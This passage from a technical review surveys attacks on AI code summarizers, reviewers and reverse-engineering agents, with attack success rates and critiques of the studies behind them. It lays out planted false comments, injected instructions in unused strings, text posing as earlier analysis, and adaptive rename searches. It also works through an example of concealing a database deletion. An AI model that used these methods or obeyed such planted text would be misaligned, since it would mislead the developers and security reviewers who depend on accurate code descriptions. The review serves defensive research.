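The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. On average, 34.5% of summaries were wrong with the control and 88.0% under attack. The control therefore accounts for 34.5 of the 88 percentage points, or 39% of the failures, and changing the routine added the other 53.5.

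The control spoiled about a third of the summaries, though it added only an ordinary routine and a branch that never ran. The researchers had chosen pages the models could summarize, so accuracy on the unmodified pages should have been close to 100%, although the paper does not report it. The control leaves the page unchanged for visitors, but it works as a simple attack on the summarizer. An attacker could cause as many failures with dead code containing misleading text, without altering a routine.

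It also affects how to read the headline result. Bernstein and colleagues' slides for NDSS 2026, a security conference, label the control score of 65.5% "clean". Someone who saw only the slides might conclude that the models misread a third of ordinary web pages. If clean accuracy was near 100%, the attack success rate was about 88%, but altering the routine accounted for only about 54 percentage points of it.

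Each model's loss relative to the control was almost the same as in the output test: 92% and 90% for GPT-4o, 78% in both tests for Claude, and 74% and 73% for Gemini. With only three models, the match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the models misread the routine equally often in both tests and made additional mistakes on web pages for other reasons.

The result applies less directly to summaries of ordinary code. The models had to say what a browser would display, so they had to decide whether the branch ran. Someone who asks for a general summary of `export_report` might get "encrypts the file if the check passes". That summary is true but could mislead a reader who assumes the check sometimes passes. A checklist would need a rule for such conditional statements, set before the attack is run.

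The test also measured only fabrications. A summary failed if it mentioned text the page did not display, and the scoring did not separate this from other mistakes. A summary that described the recipe as hidden would presumably also fail, even though it would alert a careful reader. No comparable test measured how often a model omits a step that does run, which is the error an attacker would need to hide a deletion.

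Another experiment suggests that the attack's success depends on whether a task requires the model to work out the routine's result. Bernstein and colleagues asked models to rewrite programs so that they looked like another developer's work but behaved the same way. On average, the models preserved the behaviour of 84.3% of programs with the control and 49.7% with the altered routine. GPT-4o, which did worst in the other two tests, fell only from 86.1% to 71.9%. This may be because a model can rewrite a routine line by line, carrying over the change without working out what the routine returns.

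The paper also describes an untargeted version of the attack, in which the attacker makes a condition hard to resolve instead of pointing the model to a particular wrong branch. The model may then describe both branches as if they ran, or give contradictory summaries on different attempts. The paper gives no success rate for this version.

### Warning the model

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the output test with a prompt in which they warned the models about the attack. They explained that LLMs sometimes skip over bugs in familiar code, gave an example in which a test for odd numbers had become a test for even ones, and told the models to examine all the code critically.

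| Model | Altered routine, no warning | Altered routine, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.1% | 27.0% |
| Average | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The warning did not change average accuracy under attack. Accuracy with the control rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%, so the warning did not make the models report bugs indiscriminately. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the weakness is a deep bias in the models rather than a failure to follow instructions.

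One prompt is not enough to support that conclusion. The researchers warned the models to be careful but did not make them write down each variable's value at each step, which might have forced them to detect the change. The researchers also did not test the warning on summaries.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better against the original patterns. OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly interpreted most of those that had misled GPT-4o.

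One pattern still worked well. It altered a standard routine for raising a number to a power, which can also return only the remainder after dividing by a second number, called the modulus. When there is no modulus, the usual code skips the division, but the altered code divides the number by itself, which leaves a remainder of zero. When a program's behaviour depended on this routine, the three models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 20%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0%. The same rewrite did not work in other functions the researchers tried, so the mistake seems specific to this routine.

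A single pattern chosen because it worked is weak evidence of how often reasoning models fail. Bernstein and colleagues' conference slides report a broader test in which o3 generated the patterns. These patterns cut the average accuracy of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude 4 with extended reasoning from 97.8% to 29.0%, which implies an ASR of at least 70%. They cut the accuracy of the three older models from 89.1% to 14.0%. The reasoning models therefore did well against the first set of patterns partly because a weaker model had produced them.

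The slides also describe a test of two coding agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot (using GPT-5), on 50 popular GitHub repositories. The agents could have run the code to check it, but the ASR still reached 97% in the most successful case. Bernstein and colleagues think the agents recognized the routine and saw no need to run it. The slides do not give the agents' clean accuracy or explain what counted as a success, so the 97% figure is hard to compare with the others.

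GPT-5 is the newest model in these tests, and models released in 2026 may notice more of the changes. GPT-5.2 still missed some changes in the mutation tests, even though they weren't chosen to be easy to overlook. The generator needed only about 8% of its candidates to work against GPT-4o, so a similar search would probably find some that work against GPT-5.2.

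## Comments and unused strings that misinform or instruct the model

An attacker can add plain English to a program, in a comment or an unused string, without changing any existing statement. This requires neither access to the model's weights nor a search for a routine that the model misreads. The model may treat the added text as evidence about the code or as an instruction, and the attack can work either way.

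### Evidence and instructions

Suppose an attacker adds a comment to `export_report` stating that another job has already copied the old rows to an archive, when no such job exists. A model that relies on the comment may write that the function exports the report and deletes rows that have already been archived. This summary mentions the deletion but falsely implies that a backup exists, so a reviewer would not expect data loss.

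The attacker could instead add a sentence asking AI tools to describe only the file the function writes. A model that follows this instruction would produce the summary "Writes the report rows to a file," leaving out whatever else the function does. The sentence could be in a comment or in a string assigned to a variable that the code never uses. A string remains after a tool removes comments, and often after compilation too.

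A false comment works only if the model treats it as accurate, so it can fail when the code plainly contradicts it. An injected instruction can work even if the model interprets the code correctly, since the model could recognize a deletion in the code and still follow an instruction to omit it from the summary. Models that interpret code better should therefore resist false comments better, but they may be no better at ignoring injected instructions.

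To separate the two effects, researchers could compare summaries of the same program with a neutral comment, a false comment or an instruction added, all of similar length. They could also add a harmless instruction, such as to end the summary with a particular word, and measure how often the model follows instructions in the code. Most of the tests below use false claims, and some combine them with instructions.

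### False comments and predicted outputs

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CODECRASH*, asked 17 LLMs what 1,279 short Python programs would return for a given input. They removed any existing comments and then tested three additions:

- comments that wrongly described parts of the code, for instance as having no effect on the result
- similar claims inside print statements
- a single comment giving a wrong return value, such as 3 when the function returns 2

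The models either answered directly or worked through the program step by step. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Added text | Direct answer (57% correct without it) | Step by step (78% correct without it) |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | −13.5 | −11.0 |
| False claims in print statements | −13.3 | −14.6 |
| Wrong return value | −11.1 | −4.6 |

When the models answered directly, they lost an average of about 24% of their accuracy to false comments, so the average ASR was at least that high. The test had no neutral comments as a control, so some of the loss may have come from the extra text rather than its false content.

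The abstract of the published *CodeCrash* reports an average fall of 23.2%, which is not the effect of comments alone. The earlier version gets nearly the same figure by averaging several kinds of edit, with half the weight on changes to names and code structure.

Working step by step helped most against comments that stated a wrong return value, probably because the model could compare the comment with its own answer. It did not help against print statements. Lam and colleagues found that models tended to include the printed messages in their reasoning. Print statements run, so a model tracing the program has a reason to consider them, even though the messages don't affect the result.

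Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models. On the 479 harder programs, o3-mini at its high-effort setting got every answer right without comments, but only 71.6% right when a comment gave a wrong return value, an ASR of 28.4%. At low effort, the same comments lowered its accuracy by only 19.6 points. Higher effort helped against false descriptions of the code, reducing the loss from 12.3 points to 5.6. Accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B fell by about a point or less with the wrong return values.

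In one case, however, QwQ-32B worked out the correct output but failed because the comment gave a different value. The model treated its logic as possibly wrong and went through the program again many times. It then began to invent explanations and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. Failures of this kind occurred in only 4 of the 479 programs, but they show that a model can trace code correctly and still abandon the result because of a comment.

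### One fixed comment per program

The results for security reviews look very different. Thornton wrote 100 programs of 15 to 60 lines, each with one known flaw, and prepared up to eight versions of each that differed only in their comments. These ranged from no comments at all to elaborate false records of a security review. He tested five commercial models on all the main versions, but tested three open models only on the versions without comments and those with his standard hostile comments.

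The hostile comments misinformed the reviewer by falsely stating that someone had already checked the code or that another system made it safe, and some also instructed the reviewer not to report the flaw. Thornton required the comments to look plausible to a human colleague, which ruled out crude orders to ignore previous instructions.

The ASRs below are calculated from his counts.

| Model | Flaws found without comments | Lost with hostile comments | Gained | ASR |
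|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 of 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 of 99 | 3 | 2 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 of 99 | 4 | 4 | 4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89 of 100 | 1 | 5 | 1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 72 of 75 | 5 | 2 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 of 100 | 12 | 11 | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70 of 100 | 10 | 12 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53 of 100 | 12 | 17 | 23% |

The three open models have much higher ASRs, but they gained about as many flaws as they lost, or more, so the comments probably had little consistent effect. Thornton ran each case once, at a temperature that allows some variation. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, although an effect of two or three points could easily go undetected in a sample of 100 programs.

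Another version tested false evidence more directly, using comments that misdescribed the code without citing a review. For instance, a comment might call a database query safe when the next line showed it was not. All five commercial models found fewer flaws than they did without comments, by about 1 to 4 points. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance, although they all go in the same direction.

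Accurate comments that explicitly warned of the flaw also had little effect, changing detection by 0 to 3 points, partly because the commercial models were already finding about nine flaws in ten. For short programs with a visible flaw, these models seem to have relied mainly on the code.

The scoring may hide some successful attacks. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the answer contained any keyword from a list. A hostile comment that denies a particular flaw may have to name it, so a model that repeated the denial could get credit for finding the flaw. He checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments and found one such case, so the true rate could be as high as about 21%. He argues that scoring errors cancel out because he used the same keywords for every version, but repeated denials don't cancel out, because a program without comments has no denial for the model to repeat.

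### Comments in very large files

Cloudflare (2026) began testing comments after its security team noticed them in scripts on its hosting platform in March 2026. The scripts relayed internet traffic and contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers in several languages. The company calls this indirect prompt injection, but the notices mostly made claims rather than gave instructions. For example, they said that the script was private, standard and harmless.

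The team inserted similar notices at random points in 100 scripts that it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, and asked several models whether each script was malicious. The report lists seven models and 18,400 calls, with 23 versions of each script. (Those numbers fit eight models better than seven, and the report does not explain the difference.)

Its most striking result concerns the share of a file that the comments took up:

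| Share of the file | Valid answers | Scripts called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| No added comments | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments in a large file can mislead a model undetected, while a large number of them reveals the attack. But the rows contain different mixes of scripts. A few comments can exceed 1% of a small file, while a file of several megabytes can hold many and stay below 1%. The "under 1%" row therefore contains a disproportionate number of large files, which the models often misjudged even without added comments.

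Cloudflare's results by file size allow a fairer comparison. The last row below is calculated by weighting each size by its number of scripts.

| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |
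| All | 100 | 66.8% | 66.9% |

Across the same 100 scripts, adding 20 comments did not change the average. With one comment, the average was 65.1%. The 64 scripts larger than 100 KB had a detection rate of about 51% with no added comments, so a group consisting mostly of those scripts would have a rate close to Cloudflare's 53.3% even if the comments had no effect. The high rates at the other end of the scale are also confounded by file size, because only small files can easily be a quarter comments.

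Comments may still have helped the attacker in the largest files, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3%. This implies an ASR of at least 30%, but the drop was only about five points because clean accuracy was already so low. Placing the harmful code in a large file reduced detection far more than any comment did.

One model's detection rate also fell from 90% to 67% when the team added 20 comments, while the other six models' rates changed by between −5 and +10 points. The model that dropped could read only 376 KB at a time, so it saw no more than about an eighth of any script over 3 MB. Yet to reach 90%, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 scripts that large. Some of those verdicts may have been guesses, which a small change could reverse. The test included no harmless scripts, so we don't know how often the model would flag those too.

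With 1,000 comments per script, five of the seven models called more scripts malicious than they had without comments, by 7 to 26 points. This comparison covers the same scripts, so it is better evidence that excessive reassurance can backfire. Lam and colleagues found the opposite when models predicted outputs, with accuracy falling further as they added comments. A model looking for malicious code can treat repeated reassurance as a warning sign, but it can't work out what a function returns from suspicion alone.

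### Comments rewritten after each failure

Thornton and Cloudflare prepared their comments in advance. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested an attacker who can revise comments that fail. They had an LLM write 125 functions based on real projects, each with a bug that may cause the program to dereference an invalid pointer. When a separate LLM-based detector found the bug, the attacking model read the detector's explanation and wrote comments to counter it, revising them if they failed.

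Wu and Nita-Rotaru count only the bugs that the detector finds when the code has no comment. Their ASR is the share of these bugs that the detector then calls safe with at least one of the attacker's comments. The denominator is standard, but the attacker gets up to 60 attempts per program, because it starts with ten styles of comment and can revise each five times. ASRs against the four detectors were 91% to 100%. A further test on a different kind of memory bug gave 73% to 100%.

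The ASR depended heavily on the number and quality of the attempts. A single fixed comment stating that the pointer was valid had an ASR of 3% to 17%. When the attacker tailored ten comments to the detector's explanation and counted the best one, the ASR was 43% to 100%, before any revisions.

The most persuasive comments gave a chain of reasoning or cited evidence from outside the function. A plain note worked better than some more elaborate comments, such as invented test results, because the detectors had reasons to discount those. Successful comments usually made claims about code the detector could not see, so nothing in the function could refute them.

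Ordinary variation may explain some of the successes. On the same 125 unmodified functions, one detector found 105 bugs in one test and 98 in another, so its verdicts changed even without an attack. Over 60 independent attempts, a 5% chance of a changed verdict per attempt would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. But the detectors often cited the false comment as their reason for changing the verdict, so variation is unlikely to explain most of the successes.

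The detectors also ran on small or old models, and none used a current frontier model. Two used models with about four and seven billion parameters, and the others used GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree much less once the number of attempts is taken into account:

| Study | Question for the model | Edited versions that could count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
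| Lam and colleagues | What does this program return? | 1 | Average ASR of at least 24% with false comments and direct answers |
| Thornton | What flaws does this code have? | 1 | ASR of 1–7% for commercial models and 14–23% for open ones, with no significant net loss |
| Cloudflare | Is this script malicious? | 1 | No average change with 20 comments |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru, fixed comment | Does this function have the bug? | 1 | ASR of 3–17% |
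| Wu and Nita-Rotaru, revised comments | Does this function have the bug? | Up to 60 | ASR of 91–100% |

When Wu and Nita-Rotaru use one fixed comment, their ASRs are in the same range as Thornton's. The conflicting results therefore mostly reflect the difference between a prepared comment and one tailored to a particular detector. Thornton says he did not test adaptive attackers.

Model strength probably matters too, but it cannot be the only factor. The open models Thornton tested were weak and still showed no net loss, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not test a strong model. An adaptive attack on one of Thornton's commercial models would show whether strength helps against an attacker who keeps trying.

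The comments also differ in whether the model can check them. In many of Thornton's programs, the dangerous line was a few lines from the false comment about it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker could make claims about code elsewhere. If a comment in `export_report` states that the function only reads from the database, the model can check it against the `DELETE` command in the function. If the comment states that the rows are already in an archive, the model would need the rest of the codebase to check it.

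The effect of a false comment also depends on the task, even when the programs are the same. Lam and colleagues reversed their question on 800 of the programs, giving the models the output and asking for an input that would produce it. The kind of false comment that had lowered accuracy on those programs by 12 points now raised it by about 2. Several inputs can give the same output, and the false comments sometimes led models to a shortcut that happened to work.

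### From verdicts to summaries

Lam and colleagues scored predicted outputs, and the other three studies scored security findings or verdicts. None scored summaries. The studies show that comments can change a model's answers about unchanged code, but they do not provide an ASR for false comments in code summarization. Neither the near-zero effect in Thornton's study nor the 91% to 100% in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's can be used as one.

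A detector can change its verdict while still describing the code correctly. In one of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's examples, the detector correctly traced how the program freed some memory and then reused it. A comment gave a false reason why this was harmless, and only the detector's conclusion changed. A summary by the same model might have described both steps accurately, so an ASR based on verdicts could overstate the number of false summaries in tests like this.

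Summarizers may do worse than security reviewers because a security prompt instructs the model to look for problems, while a request for a summary gives it no reason to distrust the code's author. Comments are a normal source for a summary, since they often explain a purpose that the statements do not reveal. A summary can also leave out a deletion without contradicting the code, whereas a reviewer asked directly about a flaw makes an error by not reporting it.

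The closest evidence on summaries is Pandey and Bhujang's test on security logs, where one attack led GPT-4o mini to hide or play down most intrusions. A direct test on code would need a rule for scoring summaries such as "deletes old rows, which a comment describes as archived". This summary repeats the false claim but attributes it to the comment.

AI companies publish attack success rates for indirect prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Those tests typically give an agent tools and count how often planted text makes it take an unwanted action, such as sending out private data. Leaving one sentence out of a summary is much less conspicuous, so a model with a low rate on such a test might still follow instructions in code it summarizes.

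### Real packages and the problem of refusals

Attackers have already tried both comments and unused strings against AI scanners. In December 2025, security researchers reported a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, with an unused string that told AI tools to treat the code as legitimate. In June 2026, packages appeared with comments intended to make AI scanners refuse to answer. Finding such text in a package does not show how often it works.

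The June packages were meant only to stop the model from describing the code, not to make it give a wrong description as in the attacks measured above. An ASR that counts only wrong answers would treat each refusal as a failed attack, as it did with GPT-3.5's "I don't know" answers.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation is misleading too. If an attack on 100 correctly summarized programs left 35 correct summaries, 5 wrong ones and 60 refusals, the ASR would be 5/40, or 12.5%, even though the attack eliminated 65 correct summaries. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it broke down its results by the share of each file made up of comments. It reports that two of its frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused when there were 1,000 or more comments. The 98.9% detection rate for files made up mostly of comments therefore covers only usable answers. A system that blocks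 a script only when it receives a clear verdict would have let through the scripts that got unusable answers.

A refusal can even help someone hide the deletion in `export_report` if the system merges any change that no tool flags. A study that counts refusals should therefore report how the surrounding system handles them.

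## Summaries of decompiled programs and code read with other files

An attacker who releases a program only as an executable cannot mislead a summarizer with comments. The compiler discards comments and most variable names because they have no effect on the machine instructions it produces from the source code, and developers often remove function names too. Text that the program needs when it runs, such as a message it prints or a command it sends to a database, has to stay in the executable.

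A decompiler works backwards from the machine instructions to something that resembles source code, usually in C. It can recover loops, conditions and function calls, but it has to invent names for whatever the compiler threw away. If someone had written `export_report` in C, compiled it and removed the function names, a decompiler might produce something like this:

```c
void FUN_00101189(long param_1, char *param_2)
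{
  long uVar1;
  uVar1 = FUN_00101240(param_1, "SELECT id, created, total FROM report");
  FUN_001012f0(param_2, uVar1);
  FUN_00101240(param_1, "DELETE FROM report WHERE created < date('now', '-30 days')");
  FUN_00101310(param_1);
}
```

The two database commands now contain almost all the meaningful words in the function, so a summarizer probably relies on strings more heavily than it would with the source code. That helps here, because one command begins with `DELETE`. But there are also fewer accurate names to offset a false string planted by an attacker.

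### Text that poses as earlier analysis

An AI agent that analyses an executable usually reads it in pieces. It asks a decompiler such as Ghidra for the main function, then requests other functions or a list of strings if it needs them. The agent's software adds each result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. When the model writes its summary, its input is therefore a single sequence containing the user's request, the model's own earlier remarks and text from the program. Text planted in the program can act as false evidence or as an instruction, as it can in a comment, but it can also imitate another part of the conversation.

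Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School demonstrated this kind of imitation. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, planted text in four small C programs that posed as an earlier analysis of a different program. The agent then described the other program:

| What the program did | What the agent described |
|---|---|
| Printed "Hello, World!" | Printing the first ten Fibonacci numbers |
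| Created a text file if it did not already exist | Adding two numbers that the user enters |
| Added two numbers and reported whether the sum was above 10 | Comparing temperatures and commenting on the weather |
| Calculated a factorial | Averaging a list of numbers |

The team developed the attacks against Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. All four also worked on the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

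An automated search found the planted text, using a rule to decide when an attack had worked. For the greeting program, the answer had to contain "fibonacci" and could not contain "hello" or "world". This is stricter than most keyword rules because the answer must mention the false behaviour and omit the real one. It may also be stricter than the team's own judgement. GPT-OSS-120B listed "Hello, World!" among the strings the program prints but still concluded that the program produced Fibonacci numbers. Crawford and colleagues count this as a success, although it would fail the word test if the whole answer were checked. For one of the two-function programs, the model's analysis attributed leftover text from the real program to reused older code, which would have given a careful reader of the full analysis a clue that something was wrong.

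The team searched for text that worked and then showed that it did, so the four programs are examples rather than a sample of attempts, and four successes do not amount to an ASR of 100%. All four programs were only a few lines long, and the study had no control with harmless text of similar length. The team calls the work a proof of concept and says that a human analyst would easily notice such a long, unnecessary string.

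In a follow-up study, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) built attacks for 20 programs. All 20 worked on Qwen3-8B, the model used to build them, and 65% worked on GPT-OSS-120B. This transfer rate is rough because there were so few programs, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 82%. It is not comparable with the 21% for GPT-4 in the 2023 transfer experiment because it covers only attacks that had already worked on one model, whereas the 2023 figure included attacks that had failed on the source model. Neither Naval Postgraduate School study tested a leading commercial model.

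Planted text can also work by giving a plausible false account of the program, without imitating the conversation or giving orders. In *ALIBI* (September 2026), a different paper from Wu and Nita-Rotaru's of the same title, Choi, Jung and colleagues found that such an account can succeed where a crude command fails, though the effect differed between models.

### Planted text as an order

Santos-Grueiro built RARE-Bench to measure the effects of both orders and false evidence in executables. The benchmark is based on the observation that an agent can misuse a string even when an analysis tool extracts it perfectly. The agent might obey the string, treat it as proof of what the program does, or save it in its notes as an established fact.

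The benchmark consists of small, harmless C programs. Each has a clean version, an attacked version and a control with similar but harmless additions. Automatic checks confirm that the versions give the same outputs and have the same declared side effects on a fixed set of inputs. The checks cannot prove that the versions behave identically on every input, but they are stricter than checks on the code's text alone.

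The main experiment ran two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 20 programs, giving 40 cases. The planted text was meant to make the model propose an unsafe action as the next step in its analysis. The models proposed it in 35 of the 40 attacked cases (87.5%) and none of the 40 clean ones. Because the action never appeared in the clean cases, 87.5% is an ASR in the usual sense, though it measures proposed actions rather than false summaries.

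Santos-Grueiro then marked everything from the program as data and kept it separate from the analyst's instructions. The models still proposed the unsafe action in 15 of the 40 attacked cases. A check outside the model blocked all 15 proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. This check can protect the agent's tools because an action needs permission before it runs. It would not protect a summary, because a false sentence reaches the reader without a permission step.

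The paper's other experiments did not reproduce the 87.5% rate. In a later test with 16 new programs and the same two models, the planted text reached the model in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the action. An earlier exploratory study covered 30 programs and four models, with several kinds of planted text. Without safeguards, only 38 of 480 scored responses to attacked programs (7.9%) adopted the planted order or claim. Matched clean and attacked responses differed by about 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The programs, prompts and planted text all varied between the experiments, so it isn't clear which of them caused the results to differ. An ASR from any one of the experiments would poorly predict the results of the others.

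### One planted string that looks like three pieces of evidence

An analyst who doubts one piece of evidence can sensibly check it against a second source only if the two are independent, and several views of the same executable often are not independent.

Suppose a program contains the text `credential_dump_enabled` but has no code for stealing passwords. A tool that lists strings will show the text, a decompiler will show it again as a value in a function, and a third tool may turn it into a note about the program's capabilities. Each tool is working correctly, but the model now has three records that point to password theft and all come from the same few bytes, which the attacker wrote.

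An attacker could use the same trick to hide the data loss in `export_report` by planting text suggesting that the program archives old rows before deleting them. If the text appeared in a list of strings, the decompiled code and a tool's notes, a model might report the archiving as a confirmed fact.

Santos-Grueiro compared two rules for deciding whether to accept a claim in the model's draft report. Let $Q$ be the set of cited records that are of a suitable kind to support the claim, and $k$ the number of pieces of support required. The simpler rule counts every record and accepts the claim if

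$$|Q| \ge k$$

The other rule counts each origin once and accepts the claim if

$$|\{\text{origin}(r) : r \in Q\}| \ge k$$

In the password example, the simpler rule counts three pieces of support and the other rule counts one. The analysis tools supply the origin information and the model cannot control it, so the model cannot invent an extra source by citing one.

The same drafts were assessed under both rules. The first experiment used records prepared for the test, and the second used output from three real analysis tools: Ghidra, r2pipe and angr.

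| Claims accepted | Counting every record | Counting each origin once |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared records: false claims, attacked programs | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Prepared records: true claims | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Three tools: false claims, attacked programs | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Three tools: false claims, clean programs | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Three tools: false claims, benign control | 4 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
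| Three tools: true claims | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Counting each origin once removed every false claim in the attacked programs without rejecting any true ones. In the three-tool test, the attack succeeded in all 32 cases, while harmless content added as a control led the simpler rule to accept a false claim in only 4, so extra text alone cannot explain the effect. Neither rule corrected the six errors on clean programs.

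Santos-Grueiro also repeated the comparison on the prepared records after removing the origin information, so that every record appeared to have its own source. The two rules then made the same decision in all 384 cases, which confirms that the improvement came from knowing where the records originated and not from another difference between the rules.

It can be hard to tell what counts as one origin. In half of the three-tool programs, all the records came from the same location in the executable, while in the rest they came from different locations but derived from a common earlier source. A rule that compared only locations accepted all 16 false claims in the second group, and rejected them only after it traced the records further back. The method also depends on complete records, because it cannot group two pieces of evidence if no tool has recorded the link between them.

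Drafts based on a single tool never gathered enough support for the false claim, but some also missed true ones. The rules accepted all 16 true claims with Ghidra alone, 9 with r2pipe alone and 5 with angr alone. Combining tools therefore adds useful evidence as well as false corroboration.

### From checked claims to a written summary

The two rules checked claims in a structured part of the draft, but the model also wrote a free-text answer. In the three-tool experiment, that answer repeated the false claim in all 32 attacked cases, including those where the origin rule had rejected it. Santos-Grueiro dealt with this by generating the final report only from claims that had passed the check, and the reports then always matched the decisions.

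For an ordinary summarizer, the free-text result matters more than the rule's success, because a prose summary normally has no list of claims for a rule to check and readers see whatever the model writes. Generating the summary from checked claims would solve this problem, but the summary could then include only the kinds of claim the system can represent.

The evidence tests also measured only fabrications, in which a model reported a capability that the program did not have. The tests did not check whether planted text could make a model omit a capability that the program did have, which is what someone hiding a deletion would want. Origin counting would not catch such an omission, because it assesses only the claims that appear in the draft.

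Overall accuracy was also low. Across eight kinds of test case with the prepared records, 130 of 320 answers were both correct and safe with the simpler rule, compared with 153 of 320 with origin counting. More than half the answers still failed, often because the model had not completed the task.

RARE-Bench also meant to test whether a doubtful note saved in one session is treated as established fact in a later one. The system preserved the warnings attached to all 16 notes. But neither model tried to treat a note as confirmed without new evidence, so the experiment could not show whether the safeguard would have blocked such an attempt.

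### Attacks through other files

Source code has a similar problem when a coding assistant reads more than the function it has to summarize. The developer may select only `export_report`, but the assistant can also read the functions that call it, the functions it calls and other open files. An attacker might then distort the summary without changing the function.

Code from other files can mislead a model by accident. In Ye and colleagues' example, a model read a shared helper and reported a filter that the search tool never used. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of error into an attack in *XOXO*. They intercepted the messages that seven coding assistants sent to their models and found that all seven added code automatically. Six included other files from the same project, and two included code from other projects. None of the seven let developers view, limit or log what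 the assistant had gathered.

In the attack, someone who can commit code to a shared project renames an identifier in a file that the assistant is likely to read. The program behaves as before, so tests still pass and the change looks harmless to a reviewer. When another developer uses the assistant, the new name influences its answer.

Štorek and colleagues demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot. They dropped one word from a variable's name in a web application and asked Copilot to write a search feature. Copilot had handled users' input safely before the change, but afterwards it wrote code that would let a user insert their own database commands. The attack still worked when they moved the variable to another file and imported it. GitHub has since fixed this case.

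To find effective names, the attack tries renames one at a time and records how confident the model is in each answer. When the model produces text, the later version of the paper defines confidence as the average log probability of the words in it:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. If no single rename makes the answer wrong, the attack combines the renames that lowered confidence the most. This works because two renames that each lower confidence usually lower it further when combined. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the attack keeps trying single renames.

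### What the 83% average covers

The first version of the paper by Štorek and colleagues reports an average ASR of 83.09% over five tasks and eleven models. Summarization is not one of the five, and the paper lists function summarization among the tasks left for future work.

| Task | Code the attacker edits | Models | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (HumanEval+) | Surrounding functions | 6 LLMs | 34–100% |
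| Writing functions (MBPP+) | Surrounding functions | 6 LLMs | 66–99.9% |
| Writing secure functions (CWEval) | Surrounding functions | 6 LLMs | 38–75% |
| Detecting defects | The code being judged | 3 small classifiers | 97–99.9% |
| Recognizing duplicate code | The code being judged | 3 small classifiers | 69–83% |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among the models, using the most successful version of the attack on each model. No model was tested on all five tasks. In the last two, the attacker edits the same code the model has to classify, so those results are not evidence about attacks through other files. The later version of the paper leaves the classification tasks out of its headline figure, an average of 73.20% over eight LLMs (83.67% for introducing bugs and 52.26% for introducing security flaws).

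The percentages can also exaggerate the differences between models. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama 3 had an ASR of 100% and GPT-4o had one of 33.81%. But Llama 3 had solved only about 53 problems before the attack and lost all of them, while GPT-4o had solved about 139 and lost about 47. The search for attacks on GPT-4o was also much shorter because of cost, so its lower ASR may partly reflect fewer attempts.

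The number of attempts probably explains much of the attack's success. The search made between 20 and 378 requests per program on average in the two tests of ordinary functions, and thousands in the security test. In the later version, using confidence to guide the search raised the ASR by at most 8.8 percentage points over trying single renames at random. Most successes therefore did not require a clever choice of name, because the models' answers varied slightly after each harmless change and eventually one was wrong.

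The attack success rate (ASR) is harder to interpret at higher temperatures, because the model's answers vary even when nobody edits the code. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the most resistant open model, the ASR on HumanEval+ rose from about 51% at a temperature of zero to 99.6% at a temperature of one. Only a comparison with repeated requests for the original code would show how much the renames add to this variation.

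### What might carry over to summaries

Code in other files can reach the summarizer. Štorek and colleagues list explaining code among the standard actions for which assistants gather extra context. If a function named `purge_old_reports` calls `export_report`, an attacker could rename the caller `backup_reports` and leave `export_report` unchanged. An assistant that read both functions might describe the export as part of a backup and mention the deletion only briefly, or not at all.

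The size of the effect is much harder to predict. The prompts for writing code told the models to follow the naming and style of the surrounding functions and to reuse those functions where possible. This probably gave the attacker's names more influence than they would have over a summary, which depends mainly on the function itself. A summary can also stay accurate after a small change in wording, whereas one wrong character can make generated code fail a test.

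However, the surrounding functions in these tests were chosen at random and mostly had little to do with the task. Real assistants choose related code, which a summarizer may need to explain what a function is for. In the security tests, the altered answers often left out a safety check rather than adding something obviously wrong. A summary that fails to mention a deletion would be a similar error, but the similarity is not evidence that the same renames would cause it.

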